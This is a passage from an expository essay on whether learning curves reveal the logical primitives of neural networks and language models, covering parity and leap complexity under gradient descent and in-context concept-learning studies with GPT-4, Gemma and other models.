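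The correlation was positive for all 358 languages, but it ranged from 0.22 to 0.77. Most of the variation depended on whether the language contained xor or iff, which Carcassi and Szymanik call parity operators. Languages without them correlated well with the networks' effort, and the correlation dropped sharply for languages with either one. This would be expected if parity is hard for networks to learn, because adding xor gives short formulas to exactly the categories that take the networks longest.

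Within each group, languages with more operators had higher correlations, but that doesn't mean the networks have many operators. Carcassi and Szymanik suspect that the pattern comes from ties in formula length. The longest formula has 26 symbols with nand alone but can have as few as 15 with four operators, so more categories share the same length.

The measure of effort also depends on category size as well as logical difficulty. A network that has learned only what fraction of the objects belong to a category has a loss of 0.69 if that fraction is one half and 0.23 if it is one sixteenth. Small categories therefore start with an advantage unrelated to connectives. Comparing only categories of the same size would remove this advantage, and 12,870 of the 65,536 categories contain exactly eight objects.

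Carcassi and Szymanik asked whether networks and languages of thought make similar predictions about learning, and for many languages they do. They didn't claim that the networks contain the operators of the best-fitting language. That would be strange, since the networks started with random weights and had no operators to use. The correlation of 0.77 must come from how gradient descent works.

### Why gradient descent finds xor hard

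Write +1 for true and −1 for false. Every connective is then a sum of products of its inputs:

| Connective | As a polynomial | How often it agrees with x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| and | (−1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)/2 | 3 of 4 cases |
| or | (1 + x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)/2 | 3 of 4 cases |
| nand | (1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₁x₂)/2 | 1 of 4 cases |
| xor | −x₁x₂ | 2 of 4 cases |
| iff | x₁x₂ | 2 of 4 cases |

The input x₁ alone predicts AND correctly in three of the four input cases, and its opposite predicts NAND equally well. When a network is learning AND, a gradient step can therefore improve its answers on average by strengthening the connection from either x₁ or x₂. The network soon gets most cases right and only needs to correct the rest.

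For xor, x₁ matches the correct output in exactly half of the cases, so a change that makes the network's output follow x₁ helps and hurts equally. Only the product of the two inputs predicts the answer, so the network improves only through units that already respond a little to that product.

The polynomials for "and", "or", "nand", "nor", "implies" and its relatives differ only in their signs. If a network's starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative, neither sign is favored, so the network should learn all of these connectives equally easily on average. People, however, learn "and" more easily than "or".

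### Sparse parity

The problem with xor becomes much worse with more inputs. In sparse parity, the label depends on whether an odd or even number of *k* relevant features are true, and the learner has to find out which features are relevant. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) used this task in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* because it requires very little data but a lot of computation.

Suppose 4 of 30 features matter. There are 27,405 possible sets of four, and each labelled example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so a learner that could check every set would usually need only about 20 examples. But a learner that tries one set at a time can't tell from its accuracy that it is close, because with three of the four features right, its answers still agree with the labels only half of the time. Algorithms that learn only from noisy averages of this kind need a number of queries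 that grows like *n*ᵏ, which here is 30⁴, or 810,000.

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on tasks with 10, 20 or 30 features, of which 2, 3 or 4 mattered. With a suitable learning rate, every kind solved every task within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs, although a few kinds, including transformers, needed larger batches of examples. In most cases accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly.

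Barak and colleagues show that the relevant inputs receive a slightly stronger gradient from the start, which training gradually amplifies during the flat part of the curve. The networks were not searching at random, since random search would sometimes succeed early by luck, and a million runs produced no such successes. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, estimate that when four of 100 features matter, the initial signal is on the order of 1/1,000 for a relevant input and 1/100,000 for an irrelevant one. This difference is far too small to affect accuracy until it has grown.

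People's early mistakes were some of the best evidence in the human experiment because they came from simpler rules that fitted most of the examples. On the plateau of a parity curve, a network's answers are close to guesses, so we can't infer a simpler rule from them.

### Leap complexity

A rule that contains a difficult product can still be easy if it also contains simpler ones. Compare these two targets:

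x₁x₂x₃

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is longer than x₁x₂x₃ and includes it, but gradient descent learns the longer target much faster. The term x₁ predicts the target by itself, so the network soon responds to x₁. Once it does, the term x₁x₂ provides a signal for x₂, and then x₁x₂x₃ provides one for x₃. The target x₁x₂x₃ alone has no simpler terms to learn first, so the network has to find all three inputs at once.

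Abbe and colleagues call the size of the largest unavoidable step the leap. When the target is written as a sum of products, each ordering of the products has a largest step, which is the most new features that any one product introduces. The leap is the smallest largest step among all orderings. It is 3 for the first target and 1 for the second. "And" also has a leap of 1, because x₁ and x₂ appear on their own in the sum and can be placed before x₁x₂.

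They conjecture that a network with *d* inputs needs about *d* raised to the power max(leap − 1, 1) steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs this gives:

| Rule | Symbols, with xor in the basis | Leap | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄ | 7 | 1 | 100 |
| x₁ xor (x₃ and not x₂) | 6 | 1 | 100 |
| x₁ xor x₂ | 3 | 2 | 100 |
| x₁ xor x₂ xor x₃ | 5 | 3 | 10,000 |
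| x₁ xor x₂ xor x₃ xor x₄ | 7 | 4 | 1,000,000 |

The conjunction and the parity of four features have equally long formulas, but their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. The estimates are useful only for comparing orders of magnitude. For example, two-feature xor and "and" have the same estimate, so the difference between them must come from factors that the estimate ignores.

The second rule in the table means "x₁, but with the answer reversed when x₂ is false and x₃ is true". I include it because x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ takes the values ±1 and ±3, so it is not strictly a rule. The reversed rule takes only the values ±1 and has a similar polynomial, (x₁ + x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ + x₁x₂x₃)/2. It should be easier to learn than three-way parity, even though its formula is longer when the basis includes xor, at six symbols against five. In {and, or, not}, the reversed rule takes 13 symbols, while replacing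 each xor in the parity with its eight-symbol formula gives 22, and no rearrangement gets that down to 13. The same two training curves would therefore support "shorter is easier" in {and, or, not} and contradict it in the basis with xor.

Experiments show the predicted stages. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with *d* = 100 inputs on a sum of four products, containing 1, 5, 9 and 14 features. Each product includes the one before it, so the leaps are 1, 4, 4 and 5. The network learned the first product in roughly *d* steps, the next two in roughly *d*³ each, and the last in roughly *d*⁴, with a plateau before each drop in error.

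The proofs cover much less than the experiments. For SGD, Abbe and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture for normally distributed inputs, not for true-or-false inputs. The network has two layers, trained one after the other, with limits on the size of the weights. The targets are sums of nested products, as in the experiment. Every step uses a new example, the inputs are independent, and the target depends on only a few of them. Their earlier paper, *The merged-staircase property* (2022), covers the case of leap 1 and gives a necessary and nearly sufficient condition for two-layer networks to learn in about *d* steps. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) considers Boolean targets in which pairs of products combine into larger products, as in a tree.

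The conjecture also allows a set of coefficients with measure zero to behave differently, and any finite set has measure zero. For a fixed number of relevant features there are only finitely many Boolean rules, so the conjecture does not guarantee how any particular one of them will behave. I would treat the leap as a good guide to which rules are hard, but not as a law for calculating a network's primitives.

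### Which assumptions about learners fail

The method of Piantadosi and colleagues relies on several assumptions about the learner. Some are questionable even for people, but most are clearly less plausible for networks.

The most important assumption, that rules with shorter formulas are easier to learn, can fail badly, as parity shows. It also failed in *Understanding Boolean Function Learnability on Deep Neural Networks* (Tavares, Avelar and colleagues, 2020), which trained networks on much larger formulas, some of which encode whether a graph can be coloured with three colours so that neighbours differ. The networks learned about 65% of these formulas perfectly for the smallest and largest graphs, and close to 90% for the sizes in between. The version later published under the same title (Nicolau, Tavares and colleagues, 2025) concludes that smaller formulas seem harder to learn, possibly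 because they supply fewer positive examples, in which case the effect would come from the data rather than the logic.

Irrelevant features also make a rule harder to learn, even though they don't change its shortest formula. If the rule is the parity of three features, a learner that can check every possible set of three needs at least about 7 examples to find the right set among 10 features, and at least about 17 among 100. By the leap estimate, gradient descent needs about 100 times as many steps with 100 features as with 10.

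How easy a rule is to learn also depends on the training algorithm. According to Barak and colleagues, a standard method for solving linear equations finds a parity quickly if the labels contain no errors. In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) replace gradient descent with a search for values that satisfy a set of constraints, and force every unit to output exactly +1 or −1. They report exact solutions or strong generalisation on several logical tasks where gradient methods struggle. A ranking of rules by difficulty could therefore change greatly with the training method, even if the architecture stayed the same.

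A second assumption is that the learner already has its primitives. The adults in the wudsy experiment understood "and" before they saw any objects, so their curves could reflect how readily they used it. A network that starts from random weights has to build whatever it uses for "and" while it learns the rule. Its curve therefore also reflects the training needed to acquire the operation, and much of the rest may reflect the training needed to find the relevant inputs. In one experiment by Abbe and colleagues, a two-layer network quickly found the three inputs that mattered but then had trouble fitting the products between them, and a deeper network did better.

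What a network builds may also depend on the rule it learns. In the small networks of *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), when the formula has few clauses, nearly all the hidden units that push the output upwards have negative biases, so they stay off until they receive enough positive input. As the number of clauses grows, more of these units have positive biases. The human method fits one language to all the concepts together, so it has to assume that separately trained networks share one set of primitives. The change in biases makes that assumption risky, although it doesn't show that the logical operations changed.

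Averaging over people also doesn't carry over neatly to networks. The obvious substitute for the 20 or so people who saw each sequence of examples is 20 networks trained with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. But participants differ in what they know and how they approach the task, while seeds change only these random details of training. Barak and colleagues found that the time a network takes to learn a parity depends strongly on its starting weights and much less on which examples it sees. Some runs take far longer than is typical. Averaging sudden jumps that occur at different times gives a smooth curve that describes no single network, a problem that also arises with people. The average also depends on how one counts runs that never succeed.

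Networks trained from different seeds may also learn different mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues found many explanations for each of their toy XOR networks, so there is little reason to expect 20 networks to share one. Averaging the 20 learning curves would mix whatever mechanisms the networks learned.

Memory in the human model has at best a loose counterpart in a network. In the human model, examples fade as a power of their age, with exponent *b*, and positive ones fade more slowly. A network keeps only the changes that examples made to its weights. Many training procedures also shrink every weight by a small fraction λ at each step, so the direct effect of an update falls to (1 − λ)ᵗ of its original size after *t* steps, or 37% after 100 steps if λ is 0.01. This decay is exponential, is the same for positive and negative examples, and disappears if λ is zero. Later updates can also undo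 or reinforce earlier ones, and a network that goes through its data 400 times keeps seeing the same examples. A value of *b* fitted to the network's learning curve would therefore mostly reflect the settings of the training procedure.

The remaining assumption in the human analysis is that the proportion of people who answer yes is a probability that comes from weighing all the possible rules. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for a similar reading of networks. If we choose a network's weights at random many times and keep only the networks that fit the training examples, the share of these that compute each function is a Bayesian posterior. Mingard and colleagues present evidence that training with SGD produces roughly the same distribution over functions.

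The match applies to networks that have just reached zero error on their training examples. A point halfway along a training curve comes from a network that hasn't fitted its data yet, so there is no evidence that it represents a posterior after half of the examples. A closer equivalent of the human curve would use a new group of networks for each number of examples. One would train 20 networks until they fit the first five examples, record how many answer yes to the sixth, and then train another 20 on the first six. This takes more work than plotting the loss, but the horizontal axis would then show the number of examples, as in the human experiment.

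### Networks prefer simple functions, but simple in what language?

If trained networks behave roughly like Bayesian learners, someone could argue that the human method needs only a small repair. The learner's prior favours simple functions, so perhaps we can work out the language in which those functions are simple.

The first half of this reply has good evidence behind it. Mingard and colleagues studied networks with seven true-or-false inputs. There are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions. After training on 64 inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions still fit the data, and a learner with no preference among them does no better than chance on the other 64. Ordinary networks do much better if the target is simple. When Mingard and colleagues gave random values to the weights, the probability of a function with complexity *K* stayed below a bound of roughly

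2^(−*aK* + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants. Each added bit of complexity lowers the bound by the same factor, much as each added symbol lowered the prior of a formula in the human model.

They also tested whether this preference causes the good performance. With one kind of activation function, larger starting weights weaken the preference, and networks with a weaker preference generalised much worse on simple targets. The preference has to be very strong because the number of functions roughly doubles with each bit of complexity. Even in the badly performing networks, the simplest functions were around 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. The journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025), keeps this explanation.

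Mingard and colleagues measured complexity by how much a standard compression method can shorten a function's list of 128 outputs, and they note that other measures give similar results. The measure doesn't involve logical connectives. This is convenient for explaining why networks generalise, but we can't use their result to determine whether a network prefers short formulas in {and, or, not} or in some other basis.

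Other researchers describe the preference differently. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) finds that random networks favour functions that give nearly all inputs the same answer. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) reports that certain networks learn products of few features before products of many, though this isn't true of every architecture. Franco had already defined a complexity measure, in *A Measure for the complexity of Boolean functions*, that agreed well with how networks generalised in simulations. These descriptions often agree, but not always. For example, the conjunction of seven features is true of only one input in 128 and has a short formula and a very compressible list of outputs, but its polynomial contains a product of all seven features.

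Training curves cannot distinguish some pairs of bases, even in principle. Suppose again that inputs and outputs are coded as +1 and −1 and that the starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative. Reversing the signs of the inputs, or of the output, then doesn't change how hard a function is to learn on average. Replacing each nand in a formula with nor gives a formula of the same length, which expresses the original function with all inputs and the output reversed. So for every function that is short in {nand}, there is an equally difficult function that is equally short in {nor}. Over the whole set of categories, learning difficulty must therefore correlate equally with formula length in both bases, apart from random variation between runs. The same argument applies to {and, not} and {or, not}. People's answers don't have this symmetry, which is one reason the human method might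 do better.

A network's structure can favour a particular kind of formula. In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) relate this preference to disjunctive normal form, an "or" of "and"s. In the networks they study, functions with a short formula of this kind need smaller weights and are exponentially more likely to arise from random weights. Penalising large weights strengthens the preference. The preference also fits the difficulty of parity, since the parity of four features needs eight separate "and"s in this form.

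This is probably the best case for inferring a basis from simplicity, but I don't think it justifies the general method. A two-layer network can naturally be read as an "or" of "and"s, with one "and" for each hidden unit, so the preference for that format comes from the architecture, which the researcher knew before training began. Other architectures may favour other formats. Units dedicated to particular conjunctions also don't qualify as reusable operations, even if the network strongly prefers short formulas made of them.

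The simplicity of what networks learn counts against treating parity as a simple, ready-made operation for ordinary networks, but it doesn't help us decide among the many bases that lack parity.

### What training curves can still show

Training curves are more useful for comparing two situations than for reading off a list of primitives. Barak and colleagues' experiments contain a nice example. In some of their networks, each hidden unit raises its weighted sum of inputs to the *k*-th power. For *k* = 2, and with inputs of ±1,

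(*w*₁x₁ + *w*₂x₂)² = *w*₁² + *w*₂² + 2*w*₁*w*₂x₁x₂

so every unit already contains the product that defines xor. With 100 or 1,000 such units, the plateau in the training curve disappears and the error falls steadily from the beginning. With ten, it seems to remain.

This works as a small recovery test, because we know which operation the researchers supplied. Giving the network a ready-made product visibly changed the learning curve on the same task. But the inference requires comparing curves, because a steady curve on its own could also mean that the task was easy for another reason, and a plateau can appear in a network that has the operation but too few copies of it.

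Researchers can make much tighter comparisons with networks than with people. They can copy the starting weights, train one copy on "red and square" and another on "red or square", and show both the same objects in the same order. Since starting weights explain so much of the variation between runs, pairing the runs should reveal differences that ordinary averages hide. It also helps to compare rules that are true of the same number of objects and have the same leap. If formula length still predicts learning speed, none of those matched factors can explain it.

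I think the most promising use of learning curves is to test whether a network can apply an operation it learned earlier. One could train a network on many conjunctions, such as "red and square" and "blue and circle", and then measure how quickly it learns the conjunction of two features it has never had to combine. A second network would first learn a different operation on the same features, then the same new conjunction. If the first network learns the new conjunction faster, it has probably kept something specific to conjunction from its earlier training.

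The new pair must not share any features with the old ones. According to Abbe and colleagues' results, a network with 100 inputs should take about a million steps to learn the product x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone, but only about 100 if the target also contains x₁x₂, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The network learns faster because it has already found x₁ and x₂, and it need not have learned anything general about multiplying features. If both features in the pair are new, this can't explain faster learning.

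Even then, the conclusion depends on the choice of the second task. If the other network first learned disjunctions, it might learn just as fast, because swapping true and false turns a unit for "or" into one for "and". Equal speeds could mean that the two networks share a reusable operation or that neither has one. One has to look inside the networks to tell which is the case.

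## Learning curves from examples in a prompt

A language model can learn a new rule from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, a prompt can list objects labelled "True" or "False" and end with an unlabelled object, and the model predicts the missing label. Plotting accuracy against the number of labelled examples gives an in-context curve, which is closer to a human learning curve than a training curve is.

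A trained language model's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt, so it must already have any primitives it uses, like the adults in the wudsy experiment. The learning curve therefore excludes the time needed to build those primitives, and its horizontal axis shows the number of examples. The model's training text also contains many uses of words like "or", "only" and "most", so the model starts with knowledge of English as well as whatever operations it has.

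### Longer formulas are harder in context

Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, taught four language models the invented word "bnik". Each example in the prompt gives a total number of things, such as apples, and how many of them a person has, with a yes or no answer to whether that person has "bnik of the apples". After ten yes examples and ten no examples, the prompt ends with the same question about a new pair of numbers.

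They measured complexity by the number of operators in the shortest formula, using =, ≠, <, >, ×, "and" and "or". If *n* is the total and *x* is the number that Alice has, "fewer than 5" (*x* < 5) has one operator, "less than half" (*x* < ½ × *n*) has two, and "between 5 and 10" (*x* > 5 and *x* < 10) has three. They discarded any formula that gave the same or nearly the same answers as a simpler one. They drew 18 concepts for each complexity from one to five and tested each with 1,000 prompts.

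All four models did worse on more complex concepts. From the simplest class to the most complex, average accuracy fell from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2 9B and from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B. The correlation between complexity and average accuracy was −0.961 for Gemma 2 9B, −0.898 for Gemma 2 27B, −0.884 for Qwen2-7B and −0.854 for Qwen2-72B.

These correlations look stronger than they are. Wang and colleagues calculated each one from only the average accuracies of the five classes, which hide how much concepts of equal complexity differ. The result for Qwen2-72B narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065). Replacing a fixed number with a proportion also adds a multiplication, so some of the decline may come from arithmetic rather than from "and" or "or".

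A learner with no logical operations could show a similar decline. Suppose it copies the label of the most similar earlier example. It mostly makes mistakes near 50 for the rule "more than 50", but near both 30 and 60 for "between 30 and 60", so its accuracy falls as the formula gets longer. Piantadosi and colleagues compared their rule learners with a similarity model for this kind of reason, and the same comparison would help here.

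We also can't infer from this result which operators the models have, because Wang and colleagues used only one grammar. In Carcassi and Szymanik's study of small networks, formula length correlated positively with learning effort in all 358 languages, so inferring the operators requires comparing grammars.

With enough freedom to change the grammar after seeing the results, one can explain any single difference in difficulty, so a revised grammar has to predict the difficulty of the other concepts too. *Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models* (Wang, 2025) compared "more than *p*" with "less than *p*", where *p* is a proportion, at five stages in the training of the model K2-65B. "Less than" was harder on average at every stage, although the two formulas are equally long. Wang cites experiments in which people also found "less than" harder, perhaps because they process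 it as a negation of "more than". A grammar that treats it this way would give it a longer formula and explain the difference, but Wang acknowledges that the main experiments would need repeating.

### The wudsy experiment in words

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, ran the wudsy experiment on ten language models. They replaced each picture with a description such as "medium blue rectangle" and asked the models to learn a secret rule. For each rule, the models saw one of the two sequences from the human experiment. Loo and colleagues count 112 rules in the human dataset (the original paper gives 108), of which 34 need only connectives. The other 78, which I call quantified rules, also need first-order logic, as in "the only blue object" or "same colour as a triangle".

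The table gives the percentage of correct labels over the whole sequence and over its last quarter. GPT-2 accepts only short prompts, so its results cover 14 of the 25 sets. The last row gives people's accuracy at the same point.

| Learner | Connectives only, all objects | Connectives only, last quarter | Quantified, all objects | Quantified, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90.8 | 98.7 | 70.1 | 73.7 |
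| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 87.5 | 95.3 | 72.3 | 75.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 88.6 | 96.9 | 75.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 79.9 | 91.6 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.1 | 85.7 | 65.2 | 69.7 |
| People | 85.8 | 93.2 | 73.7 | 79.2 |
| GPT-2, 14 sets | 63.4 | 70.3 | 61.7 | 70.9 |
| People, 14 sets | 79.8 | 90.0 | 69.5 | 75.3 |

The best models matched or beat the average person on rules with connectives, and Gemma-7B came close on quantified rules. Results on individual rules were similar. GPT-4 scored in the bottom quarter of participants on 17.0% of the rules and Gemma-7B on 12.5%, compared with about 18% for a participant picked at random for each rule.

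Accuracy on the quantified rules is weak evidence, though, because a model can apparently come close to human accuracy on them without learning the rules. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, was about 20 points behind people on the last quarter of the rules with connectives, but only about 4 points behind on the quantified ones.

Gemma-7B also had an advantage over people. Participants and GPT-4 labelled a whole set before seeing the right answers, while Gemma-7B saw the right label for each object before labelling the next one in the set. If the rule is "the only blue object" and the model has just seen an object labelled "True", it can answer "False" for the rest of the set. This may partly explain why Gemma-7B did better than GPT-4 on quantified rules.

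### Asking GPT-4 for its rule

In their second experiment, Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe its current rule before labelling each new set. They translated the descriptions into Python code to check them against the labels. They also did this for the most probable rule of a Bayesian rule learner with connectives and quantifiers.

For the 34 rules with connectives, GPT-4's labels matched its stated rule 96.3% of the time, and its stated rules fitted an average of 90.1% of the labels seen so far. But only 44.1% of its final rules (15 of 34) were equivalent to the true rule, compared with 82.4% for the Bayesian learner. This measure slightly overstates equivalence, because it counts a rule as equivalent if it agrees with every label seen so far.

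GPT-4's rules were often long lists of cases. For "blue or green" it gave "green, or a blue triangle or rectangle", which leaves out blue circles. For "circle and blue" it gave "large and blue". It got all three rules containing xor wrong, and its final answers matched 74%, 71% and 53% of the labels. The Bayesian learner got all three right using its "iff" primitive.

Does this mean that GPT-4 could not learn xor? Its answers in the first experiment suggest otherwise. GPT-4 got 98.7% of the last-quarter labels right there, so its average error was 1.3%. Even if all of its errors had been on the three xor rules, its error rate on those would have been

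34 × 1.3% / 3 ≈ 15%

and its accuracy about 85%. The two experiments measured accuracy on different parts of the sequence, but the gap between 85% and the 66% average fit of the stated rules is large. GPT-4 seems to have labelled the xor objects better than the rules it later stated would have allowed.

Asking for a rule also lowered GPT-4's last-quarter accuracy, from 98.7% to 93.4% on rules with connectives and from 73.7% to 68.7% on quantified rules. The stated rules may therefore describe a different process from the one GPT-4 used in the first experiment.

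Loo and colleagues think the simplest explanation for the 96.3% match is that the stated rule and the labels come from a common representation. They also warn that language models can produce plausible explanations unrelated to how they reached an answer. But GPT-4 wrote the rule first and the labels afterwards in the same reply, so a simpler explanation is that it followed the rule it had just written, as it would follow a rule in someone else's prompt. The match is good evidence that GPT-4 can apply a written rule, but weak evidence about how it labels objects when it hasn't written one.

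### Boolean substitutes for quantified rules

None of GPT-4's final rules for the 78 quantified concepts used first-order logic, and none was equivalent to the true rule. The Bayesian learner found an equivalent rule for 22.7% of these concepts. Loo and colleagues checked a random sample of 16 concepts by hand and found that only 4.4% of GPT-4's statements used first-order logic at any stage. GPT-4 mostly listed features of the objects that had been labelled positive so far. For example, it gave "large and (blue or yellow)" for "larger than a blue object", which matched 78% of the labels.

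Such a substitute can do well because it labels most objects the same way as the quantified rule. For example, "large" and "one of the largest" disagree only when a set contains no large object. This happens in 10.6% of sets of five different objects drawn at random from the 27 kinds, and only about half the objects in those sets get different labels, so the two rules agree on about 95% of objects. They disagree on a small object shown by itself, which is "one of the largest" in its set but isn't large.

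Rules that are rarely true make this problem worse. For "the unique object that is a blue circle", GPT-4's substitute, "small blue circle", fitted 98% of the labels. The Bayesian learner's substitute, "larger than itself", is true of nothing but still fitted 97%. For "the unique blue object", GPT-4's rule fitted 82% and "larger than itself" fitted 86%, so GPT-4 would have done better by answering "False" every time.

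Loo and colleagues suggest that people may use such substitutes too, perhaps because they don't expect an object's label to depend on the rest of its set. But people can't be doing this for every quantified rule, since they did learn some, such as "same colour as another object".

### Tuning Gemma-7B on people's answers

Two learners can be equally accurate but make different mistakes, so in their third experiment Loo and colleagues compared a model's probability of answering "True" for each object with the proportion of participants who answered yes. They report R², the squared correlation between the two, which is the share of the variance in people's answers that the model explains.

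The researchers first fine-tuned Gemma-7B, or trained it further, to reproduce the proportion of people who had said yes to each object in one of the two sequences. On the other sequence, the tuned model explained 84.8% of the variance, more than the Bayesian model with quantifiers. A second copy, tuned on the correct labels instead, was right 92.7% of the time but explained only 57.6% of the variance, so learning the rules well is not enough to produce humanlike answers.

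The comparison with the Bayesian model is somewhat uneven. Both models were fitted to human data, but fitting the Bayesian model could only adjust the weights of operations that the researchers had chosen and a few settings for noise and memory. Loo and colleagues tuned about 2% of Gemma-7B's parameters, roughly 140 million, on the answers for about 8,400 objects. Testing on new sequences guards against simple memorisation, but tuning on this scale could have changed the model's operations, how it chooses between rules, its memory for earlier examples or its tendency to answer "True". Any of these changes could account for part of the 27-point difference between the two copies.

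When the tuned model learned a rule, it usually followed the human curve closely, including the sudden drops where an object contradicted a popular guess. The Bayesian model learned more rules, but its curves often differed from people's. The tuned model's closer match to the human curves is probably the best evidence that it resembles people in more than its final accuracy.

The tuned model's failures matter more for the question of quantifiers. It stayed near chance on "same colour as another object", while people and the Bayesian model reached high accuracy. This is one of the few rules on which the human data clearly separate learners with quantifiers from learners without them. A high R² over all the rules can therefore hide a failure on the rules that give the most evidence about a particular primitive.

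### Rules left out of the tuning

All 112 rules appeared in the tuning data, so Gemma-7B might have learned a separate method for each. In the fourth experiment, Loo and colleagues left out 20 rules chosen at random and tuned another copy on the other 92. On the 20 unseen rules, this copy fitted people's answers about as well as the copy tuned on all 112, and much better than the untuned model.

This makes separate tricks for each rule unlikely, but some of the unseen rules may not have been new. Loo and colleagues give the example of tuning on "not (circle xor blue)" and testing on "circle xor (not blue)". These formulas are equivalent, so the tuning data already included human answers to a rule that picks out the same objects. The dataset also contains "circle implies blue" and "(not blue) implies (not circle)", which are equivalent too. A stricter test would exclude from tuning every formula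 equivalent to a test rule, and ideally every rule that uses a particular connective.

The closest thing to such a test used two rules about majorities and minorities, which don't occur among the 112 tuning rules. Tuning barely changed the model's behaviour on either rule. When Loo and colleagues added "has the minority colour" to the tuning data, R² for "has the majority colour" rose from 0 to only 0.22. The human answers for each rule came from a single sequence and about eight people, so the exact R² is uncertain.

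Loo and colleagues think tuning mostly changed the weight of concepts the model already had. The untuned model was already good at the task, and the tuned one still failed on some rules that people learned. The weak transfer fits this view, but it doesn't show whether the model lacked the concept "majority" or had it and rarely used it.

### Why Ellis found a weaker fit for GPT-4

The rules about majorities come from Ellis's 2023 paper, *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*. Ellis had earlier tried GPT-4 on the wudsy data and found it less accurate than people. According to Loo and colleagues, GPT-4's answers in that study gave an R² of only about 0.42.

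The low R² doesn't conflict with the 84.8% for Gemma-7B, because Ellis didn't tune GPT-4 on human answers. In March 2025, Loo and colleagues measured an R² of about 0.48 for GPT-4, close to that of the untuned Gemma-7B. Ellis also estimated each probability from at most ten yes-or-no answers, which adds some noise, and used only the first 15 of the 25 sets.

The difference in accuracy is harder to explain. Ellis grouped the earlier objects into positives and negatives and began the prompt with three sample rules. Loo and colleagues put a label next to each object, presented earlier labels as the model's own replies and gave no sample rules. OpenAI may also have changed the model between the two studies. Loo and colleagues suspect such a change in their own March 2025 follow-up, because GPT-4's last-quarter accuracy on quantified rules had fallen from 73.7% to 69.3%. But the follow-up's instructions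 also asked the model to guess the rule, which had lowered accuracy by a similar amount in the second experiment.

These models are also old. Loo and colleagues left even Gemma 2 and Llama 3 to future work. Current models would probably be more accurate, but many write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which would make it harder to tell which part of a curve comes from their primitives. Newer work on the human data has the same difficulty. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) combines Piantadosi and colleagues' Bayesian models with neural networks. If such a hybrid fits the human data better, the improvement could come from its operations or from the way it learns.

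### Primitives or search?

A learning curve depends on both the rules a learner can build and how it finds and replaces them, so two learners with different primitives can have the same curve. In the earlier xor example, the learner without xor as a primitive switched rules after two red squares. A learner with xor would do the same if it treated the first contradiction as noise and changed its rule only after the second.

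GPT-4's trouble with quantified rules seems to be partly a search problem. Ellis also built a Bayesian model in which GPT-4 proposes rules in English and a second language model translates them into Python. The Bayesian model then weighs each rule by a prior and by its fit to the examples. With 100 proposals per set and a prior tuned on human answers, this model explained 81% of the variance and came within 3% of human accuracy. When it succeeded, its best rule was usually the correct quantified one. So GPT-4 could state such rules, although none of its final rules in Loo and colleagues' experiment were quantified. Ellis's prompts made this easier by including quantified rules among their examples and asking for ten candidates at a time.

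In another experiment, Ellis changed the search for candidate rules but kept the rules in English. People saw a few numbers, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and rated how likely other numbers were to belong to the same concept. The Bayesian model predicted their ratings closely when the language model generated rules after seeing the numbers, but poorly when it generated them without seeing the numbers. A researcher who compared only the final fits could easily have blamed the poor fit on the language in which the rules were written.

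The learner might not search through rules. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, gave five small models lists of four words from a familiar category, such as birds or sports. They measured how each list changed the model's activations and tried to predict this change from the average of the four words' input vectors. For most layers, a single matrix used for all lists reached more than 80% of the best possible score. It also worked fairly well on categories not used to fit it. A more flexible network that could treat each list differently did no better. In these cases, a model could find what the words have in common by averaging their vectors and strengthening features that are often useful, without considering candidate concepts one at a time.

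Lepori and colleagues studied familiar categories with positive examples only, so their account may not extend to logical rules. But it shows how the learning procedure alone could make xor difficult. Write red as +1 and blue as −1, and square as +1 and circle as −1. The positive examples of "red xor square" are red circles and blue squares, whose average is

((+1, −1) + (−1, +1)) / 2 = (0, 0)

The positive examples of "red iff square" are red squares and blue circles, and their average is also (0, 0). A learner that uses only this average can't distinguish the two rules, even if another part of the network computes xor perfectly. To do so, the learner would also need to average a feature for the combination of colour and shape.

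Loo and colleagues recognise that a language model and the Bayesian learner could differ in their primitives, in how they choose rules, or in both. They call their evidence "inconclusive with respect to these alternatives". They do conclude that something about the language model is different from the Bayesian learner and closer to people. The tuned model's better fit supports this conclusion, but it doesn't follow that the model's logical operations are the humanlike part.

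When GPT-4 states a rule such as "large or blue", the "or" could be the Boolean connective, or something that behaves like it only for some kinds of content. Loo and colleagues translated the stated rules into Python with a Boolean "or", and GPT-4's labels nearly always agreed with the translations. This is some evidence that GPT-4 applies a Boolean "or" to coloured shapes, but the labels would look the same if it handled colours and sizes with separate mechanisms and used one word for both. Loo and colleagues suggest looking for the circuits behind such words, which would mean reading the model's activations while it applies "or" to different features.

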